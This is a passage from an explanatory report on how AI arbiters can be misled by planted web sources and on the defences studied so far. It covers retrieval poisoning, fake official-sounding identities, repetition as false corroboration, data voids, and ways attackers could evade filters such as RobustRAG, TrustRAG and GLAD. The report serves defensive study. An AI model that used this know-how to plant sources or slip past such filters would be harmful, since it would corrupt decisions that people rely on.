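An archived date still helps if it is earlier than the motive to plant the source, as with the roofer's photograph of hailstones. An archived copy of the trade article from 20 March, before he had any reason to look for a substitute membrane, would lower *q* for him but not for the manufacturer.

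A trusted timestamp does a similar job for a file. The file's owner computes a digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, and sends it to an outside service, which signs it together with the time. If the service is honest and its signing key is secure, the signature proves that the file existed in that form by then. If the roofer's company had timestamped its site diary every evening in April, a line added in June about the phone call would keep the diary from matching its April timestamps.

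But the file may be much older than its timestamp, and a false entry written in April can get the same timestamp as a true one. Someone can also prepare several versions and reveal only the useful one. The roofer could write one diary entry in which the owner approved the membrane and another in which the call never took place, timestamp both, and wait to see which helped him. To rule this out, an arbiter would need a complete sequence of timestamps from a system that allows one entry a day, not a single file that a party has chosen.

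C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, covers a file's origin as well as its date. It attaches a signed record, called Content Credentials, to a photograph, video or document. The record can list the camera or program that made the file and any later edits. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular signing key vouched for the record and that nobody has changed the signed content since.

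A signed record can still be false. A manufacturer could sign a picture of a forged certificate, and the credentials would correctly identify the manufacturer as the signer. A camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene or of a picture on a screen. The name in the record is only as reliable as the checks made by the issuer of the signing certificate, and the time may be wrong if the camera's date was wrong and the record has no trusted timestamp. If a file has no credentials, the arbiter can conclude very little, because most files have none and many websites remove them on upload.

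These tools are therefore most useful against altered and backdated sources. They help much less against a new false article that carries its real date. To judge such an article, the arbiter has to go back to asking who wrote it and how the author could have known what it claims.

### Parties whom nobody writes about

Discounting unknown sources may favour people and companies that established outlets already cover. A large membrane manufacturer gets its certificate reported in several trade magazines with known editors, while a small one may have only one article on a new site, which the method above would value at 1.1 even if every word were true. Claimants from regions with few newspapers, or whose language the major outlets don't use, would face the same problem.

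EUAA rejects any fixed ranking of sources. Its researchers may not exclude a source just because it is little known, but they must describe a local organization more fully than they would the United Nations. The agency points out that a local news outlet may know more about a particular event than an international body does, and that a source with poor information on one subject may have good information on another. Even a biased source can be usable if the researcher states the bias.

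The formula lowers a page's weight as the chance that a party planted it rises relative to the chance of a genuine page. It doesn't penalize obscurity as such either. A retired meteorologist who has posted daily rainfall and hail readings for ten years may have hardly any readers, but a reading from 12 May, archived that night, would be very good evidence about the roof. The bookshop results also suggest that preferring large, familiar sources would be inaccurate as well as unfair.

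Some unfairness remains, and its extent depends on how common planting is. Suppose there are 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims about obscure products, with the same *r* and *f* as before. If *q* is 0.3, an arbiter that trusted every supporting page would accept about 300 false claims, while one that ignored all such pages would discard genuine support for about 50 true claims. If *q* is only 0.01, trusting every page would let through about 11 false claims, but ignoring them all would still discard genuine support for about 50 true ones. A blanket refusal to use unknown sites would then do more harm than the planting. The formula avoids that mistake by giving the page a weight of 5.4 when *q* is 0.01, but only if the arbiter estimates *q* realistically.

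A likelihood ratio near 1 at least leaves an honest small manufacturer no worse off than if the article did not exist. Treating the article as a sign of lying would lower the ratio to 0.17, which would mainly hurt parties with no better coverage to offer. This is another reason not to assume that only dishonest parties plant articles.

The arbiter can also ask the small manufacturer for details that lead to an outside record, such as the certificate number, the name of the engineer who ran the test or the underlying laboratory report. With these, the manufacturer could do better than 1.1. This doesn't help a party whose only evidence is an honest but untraceable page.

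The arbiter may also see only part of the web. McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, argue that reliable information is getting harder to find as more sites shut out AI systems. If the one magazine that reported the certificate blocks them, the arbiter may find only a copy on an unknown site and discount it. The roofer would then lose the support of a well-established source because of a publisher's decision that had nothing to do with him. If the arbiter reported which sites it could not open, he could at least supply the article himself.

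## How language models weigh conflicting sources, and filters against planted ones

A language model that reads two conflicting pages will usually base its answer on one of them, even if its operator has given it no rule for weighing sources. Researchers have measured which pages models tend to follow, and the models' choices only partly match the weighting an arbiter should use. Other researchers have built filters that remove suspect pages or limit their influence. These filters can work well, but each relies on an assumption about how many planted pages there are or what they look like.

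### Pages that match the question

For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein collected web pages that gave opposite answers to contested questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. For one of the five models, the final set contained 238 questions and 2,208 passages. The model was given one passage arguing for "yes" and one arguing for "no", in both orders, and had to answer from them alone. A passage's win rate was the share of these contests in which the model's answer agreed with it.

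For every model except GPT-4, the passages closest in meaning to the question won most often, as measured by the kind of similarity score that search systems use to rank pages. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference. When the researchers edited the passages, adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence that stated which question the text was about raised it substantially.

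Someone who writes a page about the exact claim in dispute may therefore benefit twice, because the close match to the arbiter's question makes the page more likely to reach the model and makes the model more likely to favor it over conflicting sources. A testing body's register is at a disadvantage on both counts, since its entry for the roofing membrane might contain only a product code, a number and a date, with no sentence that resembles the question.

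Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so their experiment doesn't show that models ignore who published a page. The models they tested are also old, but the newer ones in the DRNoise experiment were similarly misled by a false document that stated its answer outright.

Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing a passage was on its own. The ratings had little to do with which passages the models' answers agreed with when sources conflicted, so an arbiter's explanation for relying on a page may be a poor guide to what influenced its answer.

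### Agencies, newspapers and people

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of naming a source. They gave 13 openly available models 7,440 pairs of tables about people, buildings and products, all fictional so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible.

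The researchers first measured the probability that a model chose table A when neither table named a source. They then attributed each table to a source and measured the probability again. The preference is the difference between the two:

preference for A's source = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

If a model chose A over B half the time when no sources were named, and 70 percent of the time when A came from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency would be 20 percentage points.

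Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. All of them preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source. They also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

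This ranking makes some sense, since a roofer can buy a trade article much more easily than he can alter a government record. But the agencies in the experiment were fictional too, so the models were responding to official-sounding names. A manufacturer that called its own website a "certification registry" might get some of the same benefit.

Schuster and colleagues also gave the models the option of saying that the question could not be answered. Most models still chose one of the tables most of the time, although they had too little information to settle the conflict. One small model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave the new option a probability of only 2 percent when no sources were named, while the 32-billion-parameter version gave it 59 percent. An arbiter sometimes has to find that neither side has established a fact, so its operator should test whether it can do so.

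### Real outlets and false identities

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used the names of real outlets, journals and online shops. The researchers showed 12 models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were labelled with different outlets, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would have favoured each outlet equally often. Several models, especially the larger ones, strongly preferred certain outlets.

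Some of these preferences depended on the subject in a reasonable way. Models chose papers credited to the New England Journal of Medicine 96 percent of the time when the subject was health, but only 19 percent when it was computer vision. An arbiter should likewise trust a testing body about certificates without assuming that it is also reliable about hail.

Other preferences were harder to justify. Some models favoured sources with more followers, and others those with fewer. Models also often treated a source's age differently depending on whether the text gave the number of years or the founding date. Telling the models to disregard their source preferences was largely ineffective, so an operator can't rely on such an instruction to remove them.

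GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 percent of comparisons when given the service's name, but in only 53 percent when given its account name on X. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit such weaknesses by inventing deceptive identities. A model's preference for a well-known outlet protects an arbiter only if something outside the model has checked that the page comes from that outlet.

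### Repetition

Repeating a claim can create false corroboration that overcomes a model's preference for a better source. Schuster and colleagues found that a model that favoured an institution's version could switch to an individual's if the individual's information appeared more than once.

They also developed extra training that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent and kept at least 72.5 percent of the models' original preferences. This training comes close to weighting sources by reliability, because the model keeps its ranking of sources even when a less trusted one repeats a claim. But the ranking is still the model's own, and the training doesn't teach it whether a particular agency is accurate or whether the manufacturer wrote the page.

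### Retrieved text and trained knowledge

Models also tend to follow retrieved text over what they learned in training. Wan and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found this, and tests in *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) indicate roughly how strong the tendency is. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, GPT-4o answered 76 percent correctly without any documents. After reading five passages, one of them planted, it answered 56 percent correctly and gave the attacker's answer 39 percent of the time. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 70 to 26 percent, so the planted passage made it miss questions it could answer from memory, and these were at least 44 percent of the total.

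An arbiter should usually favor documents over its memory, but the result means an operator can't rely on a model's general knowledge to protect it from a planted page, even about well-known facts.

### Reading each page separately

*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* cites a survey of 53 attacks on automated fact-checkers, fewer than a quarter of which had a matching defence. The "RAG" in the names of most defences below stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a model retrieved documents before it answers.

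Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, which keeps a planted page from affecting how the model reads the other pages. In the basic version, the model reads each retrieved page separately and either answers the question or replies that it doesn't know. RobustRAG then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions, so each page controls only one vote, however persuasive it is and whatever instructions it contains.

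Suppose ten pages address whether the membrane had a certificate in March, and the model classifies seven as yes and three as no. If a planter replaces one yes page with a no page, the vote is 6 to 4 and the answer is still yes. Replacing two produces a 5–5 tie, and replacing three changes the answer to no by 6 to 4. Each replacement reduces the lead by two, so the original answer is safe only if its original lead is more than twice the number of pages replaced.

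On the web, an attacker can't normally choose which pages to replace, because new pages that rank highly push out the ones at the bottom of the list. Xiang and colleagues therefore set aside as many of the lowest-ranked pages as the attacker can plant, and count the votes of the rest. If the lead is larger than the number of planted pages, the attacker can't change the result. With two planted pages and the 7–3 split, the answer is safe if the two lowest-ranked pages were both no votes, because the remaining vote is 7 to 1. If both were yes votes, the remaining vote is 5 to 3, and two planted pages could produce a tie.

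This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. However, it covers only the outcome of the vote, so if the seven genuine pages were mistaken, it would protect their mistake equally well. Checking the guarantee also requires knowing what the genuine results were, as researchers do in a test. An arbiter in a live dispute sees only the final list, which may already include planted pages.

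Majority voting doesn't work well for open-ended questions, because it would count "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" as different answers. RobustRAG can instead pick out the keywords in each answer and count how many answers contain each one. It discards the rare keywords and asks the model to answer again using only the common ones.

Xiang and colleagues tested the system on 100 questions from each of three question sets and on 50 requests for short biographies. Each time it used ten retrieved pages, one of which the attacker could control. With the model Mistral 7B, the system answered 81 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly without an attack, and was guaranteed to answer 71 percent correctly under attack. On recent news questions that required short written answers, it answered 71 percent correctly without an attack, and the guarantee covered 38 percent.

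The system did much better against actual attacks than the guaranteed 38 percent, which allows for the worst page anyone could write. When the researchers used PoisonedRAG on the news questions, a model reading all ten pages together as usual answered 16 percent correctly, compared with 72 percent for the keyword method. The defence made answers take 1.2 to 3.7 times as long, which would hardly matter to an arbiter with days to decide.

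A more serious limitation is that the system was built for questions that a single passage can answer. If one document links the dealer's trade name for the membrane to a product code and another links that code to a certificate, a model that reads them separately may answer "I don't know" for each. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones.

### When the planter holds most of the pages

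RobustRAG's guarantee fails once there are at least as many planted pages as genuine pages that help answer the question. When attackers controlled five of the ten pages, the system could not guarantee a single correct answer. Xiang and colleagues argue that attackers will usually control few pages, because they are unlikely to take over all of a search engine's top results. That is reasonable for a question that many genuine pages answer, such as which mountain is the highest in the world, but not for a data void, where there are few genuine pages to find.

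In a data void, a planter may need only a minority of the retrieved pages. Suppose a search about the membrane returns ten pages, nine of which concern other products. The model replies "I don't know" to those nine and gets an answer only from the planted page. RobustRAG's settings for short questions keep any keyword that appears in at least 0.2*n* of the *n* answers, or in three if that is fewer. Here *n* is 1, so the planted page's keywords are kept. A keyword from a single page survives whenever five or fewer pages give an answer.

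Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person could not answer correctly from the retrieved pages alone if most of the useful ones were false. Their model ignores clues such as dates and rankings because attackers can manipulate them. But an arbiter can look for evidence that the attacker can't easily change. If it finds the testing body's register, it no longer has to rely on what most of the pages say.

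*PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a later method that takes several samples of three texts from the retrieved results and combines them. In its standard test, planted texts make up 20 percent of the eight retrieved, rounded down to one. Like the main RobustRAG tests, this is weak evidence of how a method would handle a dispute in which one party wrote most of the available texts.

### Removing pages that are too alike

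TrustRAG, designed by Zhou and colleagues, is meant to work even when most of the retrieved passages are false. Its clustering stage sorts the passages into two groups by similarity of meaning. When an attacker uses a language model to write several passages for the same question, they tend to be very similar, so TrustRAG treats a tightly packed group as suspicious. Before removing the group, it checks how many words the passages share, to avoid discarding genuine passages that were merely grouped with a planted one.

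In the conflict-resolution stage, the model writes down what it already knows about the question and compares this with the remaining passages. It discards passages that seem irrelevant or false, then answers from either its own knowledge or the passages it kept, whichever seems more reliable.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. Each cell gives the share of questions the model answered correctly, followed by the share for which it gave the attacker's answer.

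| Planted passages out of five | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, clustering only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 61% | 65% | 82% |
| 1 | 26%, 73% | 51%, 27% | 43%, 50% | 82%, 9% |
| 3 | 3%, 97% | 23%, 63% | 56%, 3% | 84%, 1% |
| 5 | 2%, 98% | 11%, 83% | 67%, 6% | 83%, 2% |

Clustering is weak against a single planted passage because there are no near-copies to group it with. A disputant may well plant just one page, as the BBC reporter did with his hot-dog ranking. The conflict-resolution stage handles that case, but only by relying on what the model learned in training. Even when all five passages were false, leaving nothing true to retrieve, the model answered 83 percent of questions correctly.

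On another dataset, HotpotQA, the full system answered 67 percent of questions correctly when every passage was false, while the same model without documents answered 38 percent correctly. The stored knowledge measured by the test without documents can't explain the whole result. Perhaps it also helped that the model wrote down what it knew before answering.

Much of this protection would disappear in a private dispute, because the model has no memory of the phone call between the roofer and the owner to check a planted article against. Comparing sources with the model's memory could even do harm if that memory is out of date. A model that learned before March that the membrane had no certificate might discard a genuine register entry for a certificate issued in March.

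An attacker could also vary the planted passages. Zhou and colleagues tested passages that differed in style and reasoning, and with another model the full system still kept the attacker's success rate between 1 and 9 percent. They didn't test the two stages separately, so the model's memory may have made up for weaker clustering. They also found that unnatural wording was not a reliable sign of a planted passage, because planted and genuine passages had heavily overlapping scores on a standard measure of text predictability.

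*SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes a similar filter, which removes documents that are too close to the centre of a group before the system selects its search results. Both filters treat similarity as a warning sign, and it is a real one, but honest sources can also resemble one another. If three newspapers print the same agency report about the hailstorm, an arbiter should count them as one source, but a filter that removes the whole group would discard all three.

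### How GLAD looks for outliers

*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* presents a filter, GLAD (Geometric-Lexical Adversarial Defense), based on nearly the opposite assumption. It treats a sentence as suspicious if it differs from the others retrieved for the same claim. The reasoning is that genuine evidence about a claim shares a subject and a set of facts, while a planted sentence has to resemble the claim but contradict the evidence around it.

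GLAD uses two signals to score 20 retrieved sentences and keeps the ten least suspicious. The geometric signal is 1 minus a sentence's average similarity in meaning to the other 19, so a sentence that has little in common with the rest gets a high score.

The lexical signal compares vocabulary. The program sorts the sentences into three groups according to the words they use, with more weight on distinctive words, and assumes that the largest group is genuine. A sentence's score is

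0.6 × (distance from the centre of the largest group) + 0.4 × (1 − share of sentences in its own group)

A sentence in a group of two out of 20 gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 from the second term, compared with 0.12 for one in a group of 14. The program then rescales both signals to between 0 and 1 and averages them.

To test the filter, the researchers had a language model, Gemma 3 12B, write five false sentences for each claim in the training portions of two fact-checking datasets, RAWFC (three possible ratings) and LIAR-RAW (six). Each sentence attacked the claim in a different way. For a true claim, one might cite an authority that denied it and another offer a different explanation of the facts. The 58,385 planted sentences made up 3.1 percent of the evidence in RAWFC and 7.4 percent in LIAR-RAW, but because they closely matched the claims, they took up to 35.2 percent of the places in the search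 results.

The researchers then trained a fact-checking program on this evidence. Its F1 score, the accuracy measure used in the political fact-checking study above, fell by up to 15.2 percent of its original value on RAWFC and up to 46.9 percent on LIAR-RAW. Each figure comes from a single training run, so these results are less dependable than the filter tests, which average five runs.

The next table gives the percentage of planted sentences that each filter removed. The ranges cover two different retrieval programs.

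| Filter | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| GLAD | 85–86% | 70–72% |
| Geometric signal alone | 74–78% | 57–58% |
| Lexical signal alone | 17–18% | 25–27% |
| TrustRAG's clustering | 68–72% | 54–55% |
| RAGDefender | 27–29% | 35–38% |

These percentages look less impressive when compared with chance. GLAD always discards half the sentences, so discarding ten at random would catch about 50 percent of the planted ones. The lexical signal alone did much worse than that, so it mostly removed genuine evidence. Planted sentences probably repeat so many of the claim's words that they fall into the largest group. Surprisingly, adding such a poor signal improved the geometric one in all four tests, but this result needs confirming on other data.

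Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of the 20 sentences are planted and GLAD discards four of them. It must also discard six of the 15 genuine sentences to reach its quota of ten. The planted share falls from 25 to 10 percent, but the arbiter loses 40 percent of its genuine evidence.

GLAD nevertheless recovered much of the lost accuracy. On LIAR-RAW, it made up 73 to 80 percent of the loss. With one of the retrieval programs, for example, planting reduced the F1 score from 0.271 to 0.140, and GLAD raised it to 0.236. On RAWFC, it did at least as well as the other filters, allowing for chance differences between runs. Without planted sentences, GLAD changed the score by at most 0.012, so an operator could apparently leave it on all the time.

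### From 94 percent to 27–38 percent

RAGDefender is an earlier filter whose designers reported a detection accuracy of 94 percent. In the GLAD experiments it caught only 27 to 38 percent of the planted sentences, and in one test the fact-checking program did worse with it than with no filter. Its designers had tested it against passages optimized to rank highly in search, which often read strangely, whereas Gemma's planted sentences were fluent and used the same vocabulary as genuine reports.

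The drop may be smaller than it looks, because detection accuracy and detection rate can be different measures. If accuracy counts the genuine passages a filter keeps, a filter that removed nothing would score 90 percent when one passage in ten was planted, although its detection rate would be zero. Catching 27 to 38 percent of fluent planted sentences is still poor, regardless of how the two measures compare. Before relying on a vendor's detection figure, an operator should ask what kind of planted text the vendor used.

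The comparison with TrustRAG also needs caution, because GLAD may have beaten a somewhat different filter from the one Zhou and colleagues designed. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* tests only TrustRAG's clustering, which it describes as removing the smaller group. Zhou and colleagues describe removing the tightly packed group, which could be the larger one.

GLAD has been tested only against an attacker who didn't know about it. All the planted sentences came from one model, and the researchers acknowledge that someone who knew how GLAD worked could match the vocabulary of the other search results. GLAD would also have difficulty detecting the altered documents that did the most harm in the GPE benchmark. A copy of the real certificate with one month changed has nearly the same meaning and vocabulary as the original, so neither signal would single it out.

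### Planting in the training evidence

The planted sentences in the GLAD experiments were only in the training evidence, and the fact-checking program searched a clean collection when it was tested on new claims. Its accuracy fell because it had learned from misleading examples, and GLAD helped by removing many of them.

A disputant's planted page, like the roofer's, would normally reach an arbiter that was already trained, while it was considering the case. The experiments do not measure how often such a page would change a verdict, or how often GLAD would prevent it, so the loss of 46.9 percent could overstate or understate the damage to a live decision.

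The detection rates are more relevant, because GLAD compares retrieved sentences the same way whether a program is learning from them or judging a claim. But those rates come from searches in which genuine evidence usually outnumbered the planted sentences. In a data void, the planted sentences could be the largest group, and GLAD would then treat the few genuine ones as outliers.

### A true source that stands alone

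Filters that favor the majority answer can also discard the one source that is right. Suppose nine trade articles repeat a manufacturer's announcement that the membrane received its certificate in March, while the testing body's register gives June. RobustRAG would count nine votes for March and one for June. Its keyword method keeps only words that appear in at least two of the ten answers, so it would drop "June" before the model wrote its final answer. GLAD would probably flag the register too, because a bare entry reads differently from nine versions of a press release.

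TrustRAG's clustering might get this case right by removing the nine near-copies and leaving the register. But it could also remove three newspapers' versions of a genuine agency report and leave a single planted denial. Which of these filters is safer depends on whether the false pages or the true ones are more alike, and an arbiter can't know that until it finds out where the pages came from.

A lone correct source is probably common even when nobody has planted anything. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70 percent of retrieved documents don't directly contain the true answer. If each of five documents independently had a 30 percent chance of containing it, no more than one would do so about 53 percent of the time. Many of the others would be irrelevant rather than contradictory, so the correct answer could still win a vote, but a single planted page would then be enough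 for a tie.

GLAD's good results on clean evidence don't rule out this problem. The filter could remove the decisive sentence for a few claims and barely change the average over many. Private disputes are also more likely to depend on one document.

The filters would be safer if they accounted for who was in a position to know the fact. Under the weighting in the previous section, a register entry with a weight of 29 outweighs a trade article with a weight of 1.1, and copies of the article add nothing. The filters can't make that distinction because they compare only the texts or the answers drawn from them. An operator could still use the filters to flag pages for checking instead of deleting them automatically.

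### Panels that share one search

Having several models vote does little against a planted page that all of them read. Even without planting, Kota's three models failed on many of the same questions. Khan and colleagues found that source preferences were strongly correlated between models whenever the models had strong preferences, and Schuster and colleagues found that the 13 models they tested ranked the four kinds of source in much the same order. A page designed to look official to one model will therefore probably look official to the others.

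A majority vote among several models can even be wrong more often than a single model. Suppose a planted page misleads each of three models 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that it misleads at least two of them is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648, so the majority is wrong about 65 percent of the time. If the page misleads each model only 40 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 35 percent of the time. Voting helps only if each model is misled less than half the time, and it helps less as the models' errors become more alike.

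Separate searches can help more than additional models. Suppose a search has a 30 percent chance of returning the planted page, which then misleads a model 60 percent of the time. Three models that share one search reach the wrong majority verdict in about 19 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.648). If each model ran an independent search, each would be misled 18 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.6), and the majority about 9 percent. Real searches are not fully independent, especially in a data void, where every search engine returns the same few pages. But the AI search platforms in the Fudan study had few of their most-used sites in common, so using different search services should give some protection.

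An operator with only one set of search results could divide the pages among the models, similar to the separate readings in RobustRAG. A single planted page would then reach only one of three models, and that model could not outvote the other two if they agreed. But each model would have less evidence and might miss a connection between two documents. If all the pages about the membrane came from its manufacturer, each model would still see only the manufacturer's account.

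## Procedural rules and incentives against planting

The owner can expose a planted article about the phone call only if he sees it before the award. Procedural rules can give him that chance, and can also leave a party that plants sources worse off than if it hadn't. Courts and arbitration bodies already have some such rules, because human judges use search engines too.

### What judges may look up

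An American federal judge can accept a fact without evidence from either side by taking judicial notice of it. Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Counsel Stack's *Rule 201* reproduces, limits this to facts beyond reasonable dispute, either because people in the court's area generally know them or because the judge can readily confirm them from a source "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". The weather service's hail record might meet this standard, but a trade article about the membrane would not. The judge can take notice without a party's request but must let a party be heard, according to a law firm's summary, Phillips, Hunt & Walker's *Fed. R. Evid. 201*.

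In December 2017 the American Bar Association (ABA) applied the same limit to the internet in its Formal Opinion 478. Under the association's model code of conduct, judges may not research adjudicative facts online unless those facts qualify for judicial notice, according to the ABA Journal's *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases*. Adjudicative facts are facts about the parties, such as who did what, where, when, how and with what motive. Judges may still look up the law, according to the ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?* One reason for the ban is that information on the web may be fleeting, biased, misleading or false, as the American Judges Association's *I Will Just Look it Up on the Internet* (2018) relays.

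According to the ABA Journal, the opinion also requires a judge who wants to take notice of online court records to tell the parties, and it bars judges from having a law clerk do research they may not do themselves. By the same logic, a judge shouldn't have a chatbot do it. In *How Far Can the Bench Go?*, Gurevich notes that the opinion defines a judge as anyone with authority to perform judicial functions, so it may have implications for arbitrators.

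Judge Richard Posner thought such limits too strict when one side can't afford evidence. In *Rowe v. Gibson* (2015), a prisoner without a lawyer sued prison staff over the treatment of his acid reflux. The only expert evidence came from the prison doctor, who was also a defendant. Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, consulted medical websites and concluded that Zantac, taken on the prisoner's twice-a-day schedule, would have left his blood too soon to help with later meals. He asked whether courts could allow something between judicial notice and testimony open to cross-examination, according to the ABA Journal's *Dissenter blasts Posner's Internet research in inmate's suit over acid reflux treatment*.

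Judge David Hamilton dissented, objecting that the majority had based its decision on the research. He called the research "an unprecedented departure from the proper role of an appellate court" (The Indiana Lawyer, *Prisoner's Zantac lawsuit gives federal judges heartburn*). The defendants complained that they had received no notice of the web evidence (Mondaq, 2015). They asked the full court to rehear the case, but the judges split 4–4, so Posner's decision stood (Foley & Lardner, *Split Circuit*).

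Posner had a good reason to search, because a rule against all outside research favours whichever side can pay for evidence. A prisoner with no expert faces much the same problem as a roofer who can't afford one. Posner's decision only revived the prisoner's claim, so the defendants could still dispute the evidence from the websites in the trial court. If he had used that evidence to decide the claim for good, the lack of notice would have been a much more serious fault.

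Guidance from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) allows the panels that decide its internet domain name disputes to do limited research into matters of public record, for example by checking a trademark register, the disputed website or an archived copy of it. A panel that intends to rely on what it found will normally consider asking the parties to comment first, especially if the information isn't obvious. This precaution is sensible because one of the parties usually controls the disputed website and can change it after the complaint.

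### Arbitrators who ask an AI

Two sets of guidelines apply similar ideas to arbitrators who use AI. The Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center (SVAMC) published the first in April 2024. Its Guideline 7, which Aceris Law's *When Arbitrators Use AI* (2025) quotes, says that an arbitrator may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. If the tool can't cite verifiable sources, the arbitrator must not assume that such sources exist.

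The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body, followed with a guideline in 2025. In it, Ciarb tells arbitrators to check AI output independently and to make the decision themselves. It also encourages them to consult the parties before using an AI tool and not to use it if the parties disagree, according to Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026).

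The checks in both guidelines work best against a tool that invents things. Aceris Law reports that in April 2026 the Québec Superior Court set aside an award because authorities that did not exist were central to the arbitrator's reasoning. The court did not object to the use of AI itself. Opening each citation would have prevented the error, but it would not expose a planted article, which exists and contains exactly what the tool reported. The part of the SVAMC guideline that helps against planting is the requirement to let the parties comment.

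*LaPaglia v. Valve*, the case about an arbitrator who allegedly used ChatGPT, shows what can happen without that step. John LaPaglia, a customer of Valve's video-game store, lost an arbitration in January 2025 over the prices he had paid. He asked a federal court to set the award aside, partly because it contained facts that he said nobody had put in evidence. One concerned horror elements in the game platform Roblox, and another a cloud-gaming partnership between Sony and Microsoft. In the petition, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), LaPaglia's side inferred that the arbitrator had used AI and reported that ChatGPT had classified one of the paragraphs as AI-generated. Valve replied that this was the only evidence of AI use in a 27-page award.

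The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* on 9 December 2025 because it raised no issue of federal law and did not put more than $75,000 at stake. The judge did not rule on the use of AI. By Valve's account, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June. In September 2026, Aceris Law still described the federal case as ending with the dismissal.

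LaPaglia's evidence that the arbitrator used AI was weak, because asking ChatGPT who wrote a paragraph is unreliable. His other complaint was that the award relied on facts the parties had not seen before. If accurate, this would be a problem even if the facts came from a search engine or the arbitrator's own memory instead of AI, because the parties had no chance to respond to them.

### The opponent as a check

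Judicial notice, Opinion 478's rule on court records, the WIPO guidance and SVAMC's Guideline 7 all safeguard the parties by giving them notice of outside material and a chance to answer it. Hamilton's colleagues might have found the medical websites less troubling if the defendants had seen them first.

This safeguard works well against planted sources because it adds information that is unavailable to a model or a filter. The owner knows what he said on the phone, and he may recognize the blogger as the roofer's friend. He can help much less with the certificate because he has no private knowledge of what the testing body did in March. He might not reply if he has no lawyer and the arbiter sends him forty pages.

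Prediction markets have many more potential objectors, but each has less reason to check sources. A trader who exposes a false page helps everyone on the same side of the contract, most of whom did none of the checking. Traders with large positions have the strongest incentive both to check sources and to plant false ones.

### Fixing the sources in advance

An arbiter can't read a planted page if its rules limit it to sources where nobody with a stake can publish. The roofer and the owner could have agreed in their contract to use the weather service to settle any question about hail and the testing body's register to settle any question about certificates. They would have had to agree before the dispute, when neither knew which source would help him. A provider could also maintain a neutral list of sources, which would prevent a supplier from naming its own website.

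Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, proposed a stricter version for prediction markets in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, which a16z crypto published in January 2026. The person who creates a contract would choose an exact model version, an exact prompt and the sources the model may use. A blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, would lock in these choices before trading began. Traders could inspect the choices and decline to trade if they disliked them. To settle the contract, the locked model would read the permitted sources and decide who was paid.

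Hall works with the research lab of a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency companies, and he advises technology companies and blockchain projects. He therefore has ties to an industry that could benefit from the idea. He expects models to misread articles or invent facts, but argues that they don't have to be perfect if they are predictable, because traders can allow for known tendencies. He accepts that someone could plant stories in the named sources, especially small outlets, or try to influence a model's training data long in advance. He recommends starting with contracts for small sums.

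One of Hall's examples shows the danger of naming a single source. A contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end depended on the website of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency. By Hall's account, President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website did not show that the shutdown had ended until the next day, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost their bets. This happened without tampering, but someone with access to the website could presumably have caused the same loss on purpose, as the edit to the Ukraine map suggests.

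Using several independent sources would reduce this risk. Suppose each of three sources is wrong 2 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A majority is then wrong with probability 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12 percent. The benefit disappears if two sources copy from the third. The contract also needs a rule for real disagreements. In Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, another of Hall's examples, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. More than $6 million of trading depended on whether official information or credible reporting should prevail.

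Replying to Hall in Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, David Christopher objects that a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Small differences in the order in which a graphics chip finishes its calculations can change the verdict, so the losing side could rerun the locked model and get the opposite result. He recommends a system from the company EigenAI that requires identical hardware and special software. The company claims that the system's outputs matched in all 10,000 test runs.

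The objection is sound. In the study of disputed Polymarket contracts, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times in only 64 percent of markets, although changing search results may explain part of that. But a perfectly repeatable model would also repeat its mistake every time it read the same planted page. The page at a locked-in web address can still change, so the operator would have to save the pages as well to make a decision repeatable.

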